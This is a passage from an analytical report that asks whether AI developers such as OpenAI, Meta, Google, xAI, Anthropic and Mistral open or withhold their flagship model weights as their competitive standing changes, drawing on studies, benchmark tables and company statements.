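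The real data could easily contain this pattern. Habibi notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released most of the best closed models, so many of the large leads belong to a few companies. If those companies would have kept their models closed even without a lead, the coefficient reflects which companies happened to be ahead rather than an effect of being ahead.

Economists usually deal with this problem by giving each developer its own constant, called a fixed effect, which absorbs everything about the developer that does not change:

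chance of opening = developer's usual tendency + (coefficient × standing) + effect of the date

The coefficient then depends only on whether a developer releases its models more or less openly than usual when its standing is better or worse than usual. In the example, it would be zero. A developer whose standing never changes adds nothing to the estimate, while one whose standing changes but whose policy doesn't pulls it towards zero. The date effect accounts for anything that moves all developers the same way at once, such as a new law or a general rise in training costs.

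Adding fixed effects to Habibi's 86 models would not be enough, because many companies publish only their smaller models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 two days apart, with no change in its standing, but a fixed-effects regression on all models would count the two releases as OpenAI becoming less open as it pulled ahead. Xu and colleagues also note that openness varies across products as well as over time. The comparison should therefore use only flagships, or at least compare models that have the same role in a company's range.

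*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they disclose, selects one flagship model for each company. In 2025, the developers with open flagships were AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta. The index has had three editions since 2023, so it could be the start of a suitable dataset. But the answer can depend on which model is chosen as the flagship. The index counts Alibaba as open in 2025, but Alibaba would count as closed if its flagship were Qwen3-Max.

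A good test would also measure a developer's standing when it launches a model, because its decision about how openly to release the model can affect the gap between it and its competitors afterward. Most importantly, the test would need many changes of policy, and few developers have released enough flagship models to provide them.

Epoch AI's scores allow a rough comparison for four developers. The table gives each model's distance from the highest-scoring model of any kind at the time.

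| Developer | Model | Launch | Points behind the frontier | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 11.9 | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 2.6 | No |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2, updated version | November 2024 | 7.8 | Yes, for non-commercial use |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 11.8 | No |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | 9.3 | No |
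| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B, updated version | July 2025 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 5.1 | No |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 7.0 | Yes |

Meta closed its flagship model when it came close to the frontier, as the hypothesis predicts. Mistral did the opposite, as did Alibaba, which opened its best model as it caught up and closed the next one after falling back. DeepSeek published its models throughout.

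These comparisons are too few and too noisy to settle the question. Epoch AI's margins of error are several points wide, and the range for Qwen3-Max is 140 to 159, so Alibaba may not have slipped back. Still, the strong pattern across developers is much harder to find within individual developers.

### What openness costs and earns

*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) examines why companies open their models as much as they do. It covers 95 open-weight models that Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI released between July 2023 and October 2025. The study measures how open these models are, but it cannot show why a developer keeps a flagship closed because it includes no closed models.

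Jamison and Yu scored each AI model 0, 0.5 or 1 on six features: its weights, licence, disclosure of training data, description of the architecture, ease of further training, and ease of running it. They averaged these scores to get the model's openness index. They then built a structural model, a set of equations describing how profit-seeking companies would behave, and fitted it to the data.

In one equation, openness made outside developers more likely to build on weaker models, but it had less effect for stronger ones. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, where the median model scored 0.17, the estimated benefit of openness fell to zero at about 0.43. Jamison and Yu suggest that most people can't afford to run large models themselves, so extra openness is less useful to them.

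In a second equation, a hundred more of these outside developers were associated with an improvement of about 0.05, on the same scale, in the quality of the company's next model. This estimate comes from 62 pairs of successive models and is only weakly significant. It also doesn't show that outsiders caused the improvement, since a company with a large budget may attract more users and build a better next model anyway.

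The third part compares the costs of openness with its benefits. Nobody can observe the costs, which include help to competitors, so Jamison and Yu inferred them. They assumed that each outside adopter gave the company an immediate benefit of 2.5 units. They then calculated what the costs would have to be for the openness seen in the data to be the choice of a company that cared only about immediate benefits. Holding those costs fixed, they estimated how much the immediate benefits would cover and how much the expected future benefits would cover.

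The immediate benefits of opening a model covered less than half of the cost. Jamison and Yu conclude that companies open their models mainly as an investment, expecting outside developers to help them build better models later. They estimated the immediate benefit separately for four companies, and it was clear only for Alibaba. The estimates for DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

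This finding depends heavily on the calibration, meaning the choice of values that the data could not supply. Jamison and Yu assumed that an adopter's immediate value was 2.5 units when they worked out the costs, but their final estimate was 0.03, about eighty times smaller. Ideally, they would have put the new value back into the first step and repeated the calculation until the two agreed, but they report that this procedure was unstable. When they tried starting values of 1 and 5, the estimated costs changed enormously, although future benefits still made up most of the total. The comparison therefore holds under several assumptions about cost, but it does not measure what any company actually earned or lost.

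Like the theories, these equations include no motive other than profit. If DeepSeek published partly out of conviction, or Alibaba because the Chinese government encouraged it, the calculation could attribute the effect of those motives to expected future benefits.

Jamison and Yu's study is less informative about competitive standing than it first appears. They allowed for an extra cost of openness that rises as a model approaches the frontier, and estimated it to be close to zero. They caution that such a cost may still exist, because the equation for outside developers already accounts for much of the same variation. Average openness does fall among models near the frontier, which looks like support for the hypothesis.

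Part of that fall may come from how the index scores large models. A model loses points if it needs very powerful computers to run or train further, and more capable models are often larger. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.42, while a smaller model that DeepSeek derived from it scored 0.67. The two scored the same on weights, licence, data and architecture, and differed only in how easily people could run and adapt them. A company can therefore appear less open simply because it published a bigger model.

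### Downloads and licences

An AI company may benefit from openness when outside developers build on its models, but that work is heavily concentrated on one family of models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. In February 2026, 69% of newly adapted models were built on Alibaba's Qwen. Meta's share had fallen from 44% in August 2024 to 11%. People downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times that month, more than twice the combined total for the next eight major organisations.

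A developer could lose its reason to publish when outsiders move to a competitor's open model. Among the ten most used open models on OpenRouter each month, Meta's share of use fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero a year later. A few months after that, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. This sequence suggests that Meta may have closed its flagship because openness had stopped bringing in users, rather than because the new model was close to the frontier.

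Download figures are a poor guide to how openly developers release their flagship models. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters, far smaller than any current flagship, so a company could withhold its best model for years and still top the download charts with small ones.

Licence data from Hugging Face are similarly limited because they leave out models whose weights were never published, which are needed for a comparison between open and closed models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined about two million models on the site and found that permissive licences made up more than 60% of those reported. Most of these models are not flagships, and many are adaptations of other people's work. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) goes back further, combining weekly downloads since June 2020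 with information on access restrictions, which could show whether developers tighten the terms on their published models as those models improve.

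## Did American developers change their policies as their standing changed?

OpenAI and Meta have each published a flagship model and later withheld one, so their histories allow a comparison of the same developer at different times, which the statistics mostly lack. Google, xAI and Anthropic have also moved up or down the rankings. Nvidia and Amazon have stayed behind the frontier throughout, so their records show less about whether policy changes with standing.

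### OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to share its research, but its founders did not expect to share everything for ever. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Elon Musk, a co-founder and donor, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He said it would then be "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing would help with recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), a reply to a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of abandoning its mission, so it had an interest in choosing emails that supported its side. OpenAI had also said in its April 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published.

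This is very close to the project Bostrom described, which starts open to attract researchers and closes when the stakes rise. But Sutskever tied the change to how powerful AI had become, and he did not mention OpenAI's rank in his email. A lab following his plan would close even if all its rivals were equally good. OpenAI took the lead at about the time its models became powerful, so it is hard to tell which of the two prompted the change.

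In June 2018 OpenAI published the weights of its first GPT model, which had set records on nine of the twelve language tests the company tried. OpenAI had no product to protect at the time. When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights. The announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, warned that people might use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August, then the full model on 5 November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

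By November, withholding GPT-2 protected very little. Two graduate students at Brown University had trained and published their own copy in August, and Google had released T5, a model with 11 billion weights, in October. The November release fits both OpenAI's stated reason and the competitive explanation.

GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. OpenAI never published them. It opened a paid API in June, explaining that sales would fund its research, that few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and that it could cut off people who misused it. None of these reasons concerned competitors, but in March 2023 the *GPT-4 Technical Report* cited "the competitive landscape" alongside safety as a reason for leaving out the model's size, architecture and training methods. Sutskever told The Verge that month that OpenAI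 had been wrong to share as much as it once did.

OpenAI's next change came after its lead had shrunk. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek published R1, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that changing the strategy was not the top priority. In the same question-and-answer session, he predicted that OpenAI would have less of a lead than in previous years.

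In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5. It said it wanted to make AI more widely accessible and give developers a capable American open model to build on. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI tested the risks of gpt-oss and then approved its release, partly because it was weaker than the best closed models.

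Altman linked the new strategy to a narrower lead about as directly as an executive is likely to. But OpenAI kept its flagship closed then and has done so since, including in November 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second. OpenAI has never been far behind since GPT-3, so its record cannot show whether falling further behind would make it publish its best model.

### Meta, from Llama to Muse Spark

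Meta released the first LLaMA model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. Llama 2 followed in July under a licence that allowed commercial use, except by companies with more than 700 million monthly users. In July 2024 Llama 3.1 405B brought Meta within 71 days of the frontier on Raschka's measure.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* on the day Llama 3.1 came out. He wrote that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and that he did not want another company to have the same power over the models Meta depended on. He also hoped that outsiders would improve Llama and make it an industry standard.

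Zuckerberg also explains in the essay why publishing its models did Meta little harm. Meta's business was not selling access to models, so releasing them did not reduce its revenue. He also expected competition to remain so close that publishing any one model would not give away a large advantage. Those arguments would no longer apply if Meta started selling access or built a model well ahead of everyone else's. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he had already said that Meta had not committed to releasing everything it made.

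Meta published two Llama 4 models in April 2025, and the better one, Maverick, was far behind the frontier. Critics widely dismissed Llama 4 as a dud (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta later admitted that it had used specially tuned, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores. It also postponed Behemoth, the largest model in the family, and executives reportedly discussed abandoning it (Engadget, *Meta is reportedly working on a new AI model called 'Avocado'*).

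Zuckerberg became more cautious about openness within four months. In his essay *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, he wrote that AI more capable than people would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. On a call with investors the same day, he said that some new models were too large for most people to use and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. He still expected Meta to lead in open source, but not to "open source everything that we do".

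Bloomberg Law's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that by December Zuckerberg was also steering Meta toward a model that customers would pay to use. People familiar with the plans said it might be closed. His 2024 argument for openness had relied partly on the fact that Meta didn't sell access to its models.

Meta was still well behind. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that Avocado, the model Meta was then developing, had done worse than systems from Google and others at coding, reasoning and writing, and that Meta had postponed its launch (cited in MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*). Sources told Axios that Meta did not expect its coming models to fully surpass the next ones from OpenAI and Anthropic (cited in Chang's *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI*).

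On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark and kept the weights private. People could use the model in Meta's apps, and selected partners could try it through an API. Kahn points out that this made Muse Spark harder to access than rivals' paid models. It scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored between 92.7% and 94.3%. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) acknowledges weaknesses in coding and in long tasks that a model does by itself.

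Meta therefore closed its flagship while it was behind, contrary to the simple rule that leaders close and followers open. The more exact hypothesis that a developer closes as its gap narrows fits this case better, because Meta's gap at launch on Epoch AI's index had fallen from 11.9 points to 2.6.

The order of events is a problem even for the exact version. Zuckerberg began to retreat in July 2025, when Llama 4 was still Meta's best model and about nine months before the company's standing improved. Meta may have been acting on the position it expected to reach. In June 2025 it had paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang to run a new laboratory. A company that expects to reach the frontier might stop publishing in advance. But Meta's reported expectations were modest, and almost every developer hopes to catch up, so such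 hopes could explain nearly any decision to close.

### Meta since April 2026

Meta still releases open models. When Muse Spark came out, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The first, Muse Glimmer, arrived on 10 August. It has 30 billion weights and runs on a personal computer. It was Meta's first open release in more than a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026).

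On the same day, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026). In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg defended spreading AI widely on political grounds, arguing that concentrating such power in a few institutions would be dangerous and that individuals should decide how to use it. He also said that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), so the company kept a formal way to hold a model back.

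Nolan also suggests a commercial motive. Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and openness might help it regain momentum. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) likewise describes Meta as struggling to keep up with its closed rivals.

The table lists Meta's main language models since April. The September, October and November entries are based on index scores with different scales, so only the positions are comparable.

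| Launch in 2026 | Model | Standing at the time | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | 2.6 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index | No |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagships on a coding leaderboard | No |
| Between 9 July and 10 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Probably behind the best Chinese open-weight model | Yes, on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open |
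| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Small model | Yes |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Third on the Intelligence Index | Undecided at launch; no release known |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Full version two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index | No release known |
| 9 November | Muse Ember | Small model | No release known; offered through Meta's API and coding tool |

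The July coding result comes from Fortune (2026), the September ranking from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), and the October comparison from Riley's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (2026). The September ranking was for a version of Spark 1.3 that only Meta's partners could use.

Muse Spark Open is a substantial release, with 816 billion weights. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks it as the strongest American open-weight model at the time by a wide margin, though behind China's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. He thinks it is probably Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which lowered its Intelligence Index score by about one point.

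If Lambert is right, Meta published the weights of a model that had recently been its flagship. Spark 1.2 came out between 9 July and 10 August, and Meta released the weights 66 to 98 days later, so the model probably meets the three-month limit for counting a flagship as open. By the day it released the weights, however, Meta had launched better closed models in September and October.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) explains the release by saying that "we want everyone to have access to the best models", but Meta had launched Muse Wonder three days earlier and kept it closed. The licence is also stricter than that explanation suggests. Lambert lists an acceptable-use policy, a requirement that products display "Built with Muse", and a separate agreement for companies that use the model in products and earn more than $20 million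 a month. These terms also apply to text the model produces. The revenue limit affects many more companies than Llama 2's limit of 700 million users did.

Meta's openness tracked its standing more closely from Spark 1.2 to Muse Wonder than at any other time. When Meta promised to publish Spark 1.2, Kimi K3 was already out and was probably better. The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that in September Wang described Spark 1.3 as ahead of every current Chinese model and competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and that Meta had not decided whether to publish it. Muse Wonder, which came even closer to the best closed models on several tests, launched without public weights. Habibi's theory predicts each of these steps for a company whose lead over the best free model is growing. But the steps span only about three months, and Meta may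 simply publish models some time after launch, in which case it could still publish Spark 1.3 and Wonder.

A change in the tests has since made Meta's standing harder to describe. The version of the Intelligence Index introduced at the end of October relies mostly on private tests. Muse Wonder scores 44 on it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). That is 21 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 and two behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download. Muse Wonder Full may score higher, but it was not among the top ten in early December. On this measure, Meta is selling access to a flagship that is no better than a model available for free. But its executives launched Wonder two weeks before the new index appeared, when the scores they had put it close to the front.

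### Google

Google published the weights of BERT in 2018 and T5 in 2019, when each had the best results on standard tests of language understanding. These models and the first GPT model are counterexamples to the claim that no developer publishes its flagship while leading. Few companies earned money from language models then, so Google and OpenAI gave up little by publishing them. None of the seven developers discussed here has published a flagship model while it was leading since OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3.

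Google first became less open without a clear change in its standing. It kept the weights of LaMDA (2021) and PaLM (2022) private, although PaLM did better than GPT-3 on most of the tests that Google reported, so Google was no further behind than when it had released T5's weights. ChatGPT then overtook Google in public use. In May 2023 the Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff that February not to publish findings until Google had used them in products. Falling behind made the company more secretive, although this rule covered research papers rather than weights.

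Google has kept Gemini closed since launching it in December 2023. Two months after that launch, it introduced the open-weight Gemma family, whose largest model then had 7 billion weights. Google described Gemma as a contribution to the open community in the tradition of BERT and T5, built with the same research and technology as Gemini. Gemma models have stayed fairly small. The one Meta compared with Muse Glimmer in August 2026 has 31 billion weights.

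Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October 2026, although Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken it by mid-November. Google has kept its flagship closed while it was ahead, behind and ahead again. Having separate open and closed product lines lets Google get some of the benefits of openness without publishing its best work, and this arrangement seems to depend little on its current rank.

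### xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023. In March 2024, about two weeks after suing OpenAI over its change of mission, he had xAI publish the 314 billion weights of its model Grok-1. Users had already had access to Grok-1 for more than four months, and xAI announced its successor eleven days after publishing the weights.

Musk said at the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025 that xAI would publish each version once the next one was fully ready. The company took longer with Grok 2, publishing its weights in August 2025, a year after launch and after both Grok 3 and Grok 4 had come out.

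xAI's standing changed a good deal over these years. Grok-1 was well behind GPT-4, while Grok 4 took first place on the Intelligence Index in July 2025. By December 2026 Grok 4.7 had dropped out of the top ten. xAI launched all these flagships without public weights, whether it was ahead or behind.

Musk's policy depends on a model's age, so a company of any rank can follow it. It partly fits the competitive explanation, because an old model has usually lost most of its commercial value. AI Frontiers describes American developers as converging on "open source behind the frontier, closed source at the cutting edge". That described OpenAI well in August 2025, and Muse Spark Open fits it too. But the description concerns which model a company gives away, and two companies with very different standing can both give away their second-best model.

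### Nvidia and Amazon

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train large models, has been the most consistently open of the large American companies. It published Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024 and offered it to other developers as a source of training data. In December 2025 it announced the Nemotron 3 family, first publishing the weights of the smallest model along with much of its training data and code. Chief executive Jensen Huang presented the family as an open platform for building AI agents.

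More AI development generally increases demand for chips, so Nvidia can profit from a model it gives away. Its models have always been behind the frontier, so it has never had to choose between selling access to a leading model and giving it away to help the many companies that buy its chips.

Amazon did change its policy. The Nova models it launched in December 2024 were closed, and customers used them through Bedrock, the company's cloud service for AI models. Its Ergo model, published on 1 December 2026, is its first flagship with public weights, and it trails the frontier by about six months. Like Nvidia, Amazon has another product to sell, and people who download Ergo may well rent Amazon's computers to run it.

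Amazon was a follower when it published its flagship, which fits the hypothesis. But it was already a follower when it launched Nova, so its rank does not explain why its policy changed. Amazon may have fallen further behind before the change, but Raschka's lag estimates cover only open-weight models and do not include Nova.

### Anthropic

Anthropic went from newcomer to leader without changing its policy. Founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, it has never published the weights of a Claude model. When it began selling access in March 2023, Claude was less capable than OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out on the same day. A year later, Claude 3 Opus took first place in Arena's user votes. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the Intelligence Index too.

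Anthropic's stated reasons are mainly about safety. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it wrote that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It began to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic was therefore willing, by its own account, to let competitors catch up before it sold a model, and its standing did affect when it began to sell access.

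Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, commits the company to protecting model weights more strongly against theft as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Publishing those weights would have defeated the purpose of guarding them. In a podcast interview that July, chief executive Dario Amodei took a more commercial view of other companies' open models, calling openness a "red herring" because, as a competitor, he cared about how good a model was.

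Anthropic also earns its money by selling access to its models, so its business would favour keeping them closed even without its safety policy. Whatever its motive, Anthropic stayed closed while it was behind, so its case doesn't support the idea that being behind makes companies publish.

### Which cases fit

In the table, a case fits if the developer's policy for its flagship moved in the predicted direction as the developer's standing changed. A case does not fit if the policy moved the other way or stayed the same through a large change in standing. The remaining cases are undecided. Meta's closure of Muse Spark appears twice because whether it fits depends on the measure.

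The idea that leaders keep their models closed holds up fairly well after 2020, when developers began selling access to models, but the idea that followers publish theirs does not. Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta all kept flagship models closed while they were behind, and only Nvidia, Amazon and, at times, Meta published theirs.

| Case | Measure of standing | What changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
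| OpenAI, 2018 to 2020 | Language tests, then model size | It pulled ahead and stopped publishing its flagship | Fits |
| OpenAI, 2020 to 2026 | Capability indexes | Its lead shrank; it published smaller models and kept the flagship closed | Undecided |
| Meta, April 2025 to April 2026 | Rank | It was a follower when it published Llama 4 and when it closed Muse Spark | Does not fit |
| The same | Gap at launch on Epoch AI's index | The gap fell from 11.9 to 2.6 points and it closed, but its retreat began earlier | Fits, apart from the timing |
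| Meta, July to October 2026 | Intelligence Index and Lambert's ranking | It published Spark 1.2 and kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed | Fits so far |
| Google, 2019 to 2026 | Language tests, then capability indexes | It closed without losing or gaining much ground, then stayed closed while behind and while ahead | Does not fit |
| xAI, 2023 to 2026 | Intelligence Index; comparison with GPT-4 for Grok-1 | It rose to first and fell back, with every flagship closed at launch | Does not fit |
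| Nvidia, 2024 to 2026 | General capability | It was behind and open throughout | Undecided |
| Amazon, 2024 to 2026 | Raschka's lag, for Ergo only | It was behind throughout and went from closed to open | Undecided |
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2026 | Arena, then the Intelligence Index | It rose from follower to leader and stayed closed | Does not fit |

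## What have European developers opened and closed?

Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. It has published more large language models than any other European company and has switched its flagship between open and closed several times. It is therefore the best European case for comparing one developer's openness policies over time.

### From Mistral 7B to a closed flagship

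On 27 September 2023 Mistral published its first model, Mistral 7B, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The company's founding statement, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), gave its mission as "to spearhead the revolution of open models". It argued that open models would help to fight censorship and offer an alternative to an "emerging AI oligopoly".

In the same statement, Mistral announced that it would sell proprietary models. Customers would receive the weights and code and run the models on their own machines or in a private cloud. Mistral also promised to release "the strongest open models", a wording that allowed it to keep its own strongest model proprietary.

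Mistral 7B scored about 60 on MMLU, the multiple-choice test that Habibi used, while GPT-4 scored 86. On 11 December Mistral announced two better models. It published Mixtral 8x7B, which scored about 71, and sold access to Mistral Medium, which scored about 75. Mistral had stopped publishing its best model within eleven weeks of its founding statement.

The change attracted little attention until 26 February 2024, when the company launched Mistral Large, also without public weights. Mistral AI's *Au Large* (2024) ranked it second only to GPT-4 among models generally available through an API. It scored about 81 on MMLU, 5 points behind GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it a week later. Microsoft began selling Mistral Large through its Azure cloud service, gave Mistral access to Azure's computers and invested $16.3 million, according to *Mistral AI Extends Its Portfolio*.

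Critics accused Mistral of abandoning openness, partly because it had campaigned a few months earlier for lighter European rules on open models. Chief executive Arthur Mensch replied in a post that open models were still coming and asked for patience, because "1.5k H100s [Nvidia chips] only got us this far" (The Decoder, 2024). In an interview with the investor Elad Gil, *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, he described an "open core" approach of adding commercial models to a base of free ones. The investor Andreas Goeldi told Sifted that Mistral had to earn more from its models to become a real business.

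Safety does not explain the closure. Mensch told TIME in 2024 that he saw no risk in open-sourcing models: "I only see benefits."

### Free for research, paid for business

Mistral kept publishing weaker models, including Mixtral 8x22B in April 2024. In May it introduced a licence that barred commercial use, and first applied it to Codestral, a model for programmers. Mistral explained that other companies were building "high-margin products" with its models, and that this did not always contribute to its success, research and independence.

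In July Mistral applied similar terms to its flagship, Mistral Large 2. Anyone could download the model for research, but businesses had to buy a licence to run it. Mistral was still about 5 points behind the best models on MMLU, so a change in its distance from the frontier does not explain why it became more open. The free competition had changed much more. The day before, Meta had published Llama 3.1 405B, which was stronger than Large 2. In Habibi's theory, a strong free rival makes staying closed less profitable. Meta had said in April that it was training a model of that size, so Mistral had time to plan for it.

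On 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek published R1, Mistral released a small model under Apache 2.0 and said it would gradually stop using its research licence for general-purpose models. Mensch told Fortune (2025) in March that Mistral remained fully committed to open source. But in May the company launched Medium 3, then its best model, without releasing the weights. By September most of its open models were the smaller ones, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm.

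Capability does not easily explain why Mistral withheld the weights of Medium 3. The company had fallen further behind the frontier since updating Large 2, and customers could already download the stronger DeepSeek-R1 for free.

### Large 3 and Large 4

Mistral released Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 license on 2 December 2025. Mistral reported that it ranked sixth among open models in Arena's user votes. It scored 23 on version 4 of the Intelligence Index, when the best model scored 51 and the best open-weight model scored 42.

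Large 3 was Mistral's biggest model but not its highest-scoring one. OKX's *Trending topics*, which reposted results from Artificial Analysis, listed the closed Magistral Medium 1.2 at 27. Magistral is a reasoning model. It works through a problem at length before answering, which usually raises scores on such tests. In March 2026 Mistral published Small 4 under Apache 2.0, and it also scored 27. Mistral therefore returned to open flagships more gradually than the launch of Large 3 suggests.

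With Large 4, Mistral again published its most capable model, but under stricter terms. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) pointed out that Mistral's documentation listed the licence as "Coming soon" when the preview opened on 6 October 2026. The entry for Large 3, by contrast, gave the licence as Apache 2.0. Mistral released Large 4's weights and licence on 29 October, after three weeks of further training and of tests with security companies and public authorities.

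Under the terms described in KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), a company may use the model internally, alter it, or build it into a product without paying Mistral. A company that sells hosted models and lets customers largely control what goes into them needs a separate licence for any commercial use. This requirement affects cloud providers most, including European ones.

Large 4 scored 26 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, one point more than its preview. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 59, and the best open models available that day had 32. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, calling Large 4 "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". But Mistral's own chart of one cybersecurity index shows Large 4 at 51%, behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash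 at 57%. Large 4 did lead the open models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, by 41% to 40%. Six days later Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 67%.

Stock emphasised control as well as quality. He told Nolan that customers in regulated industries worried about losing access to closed models. In June a US export-control directive had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for nearly three weeks. Mensch made a similar case in July, warning that closed providers gain "immense leverage" over their customers. The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* noted that this was also a pitch for Mistral's products. The founding statement had already combined a belief in openness with the sale of private installations, so executives' statements cannot show whether belief or commercial interest mattered more.

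The table lists the models that show the main changes in Mistral's policy. The gaps are on four different scales, so only gaps on the same scale are comparable.

| Launch | Model | Weights public? | Points behind the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Yes, Apache 2.0 | 26 on MMLU |
| December 2023 | Mistral Medium | No | 11 on MMLU |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | No | 5 on MMLU |
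| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Yes, for non-commercial use | About 5 on MMLU |
| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | No | 11.8 on Epoch AI's index |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Yes, Apache 2.0 | 28 on the Intelligence Index, version 4 |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Yes, with limits on hosting companies | 33 on the Intelligence Index, version 5 |

### Standing or private deployments?

Mistral closed its flagship model as it approached the frontier in 2023 and 2024, and later published large models when it was far behind. Medium 3 is an exception, because Mistral kept it closed while behind. The timing in 2023 also fits the hypothesis poorly, because Mistral already planned to sell proprietary models when its only model was 26 points behind GPT-4. It may have been waiting until it had a model worth selling.

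Revenue from private deployments better explains why Mistral kept Medium 3's weights closed. Mistral offered to install the model on customers' own servers. A bank could have downloaded DeepSeek-R1 for free, but it might have wanted a European supplier, technical support and a model that its regulator would accept. Such customers may pay for a model that scores lower than a free one. But Mistral was the leading European supplier throughout, so its rank in Europe cannot explain why its policy kept changing.

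Private deployments explain the Large 4 licence less well, because it lets most companies run the model on their own servers for free. Mistral gave up the fee it had charged for private commercial use of Large 2. It kept control of the hosting business, and by then it had its own data centres and a service called Forge for customising models. Like the research licence in 2024, the Large 4 licence protects what Mistral was selling when it released the model.

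Strong free models from China probably made the old fee harder to charge, so competitive standing still matters in this account, but it is measured against free models rather than the frontier. The licences of the two latest flagships are also consistent with this account. Mistral gave away Large 3, which had a little over half the score of the best open-weight model, with almost no conditions. It restricted who could sell access to Large 4, which had about four fifths of the best score on the day of its release.

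The revenue explanation could fit almost any licence after the fact. Mensch told the Financial Times in February 2026 that revenue was running above $400 million a year, but that total does not separate hosting, licences and services. A breakdown by year would show whether Mistral stopped charging for private use because the income was small or because it had found something better to sell.

### Black Forest Labs

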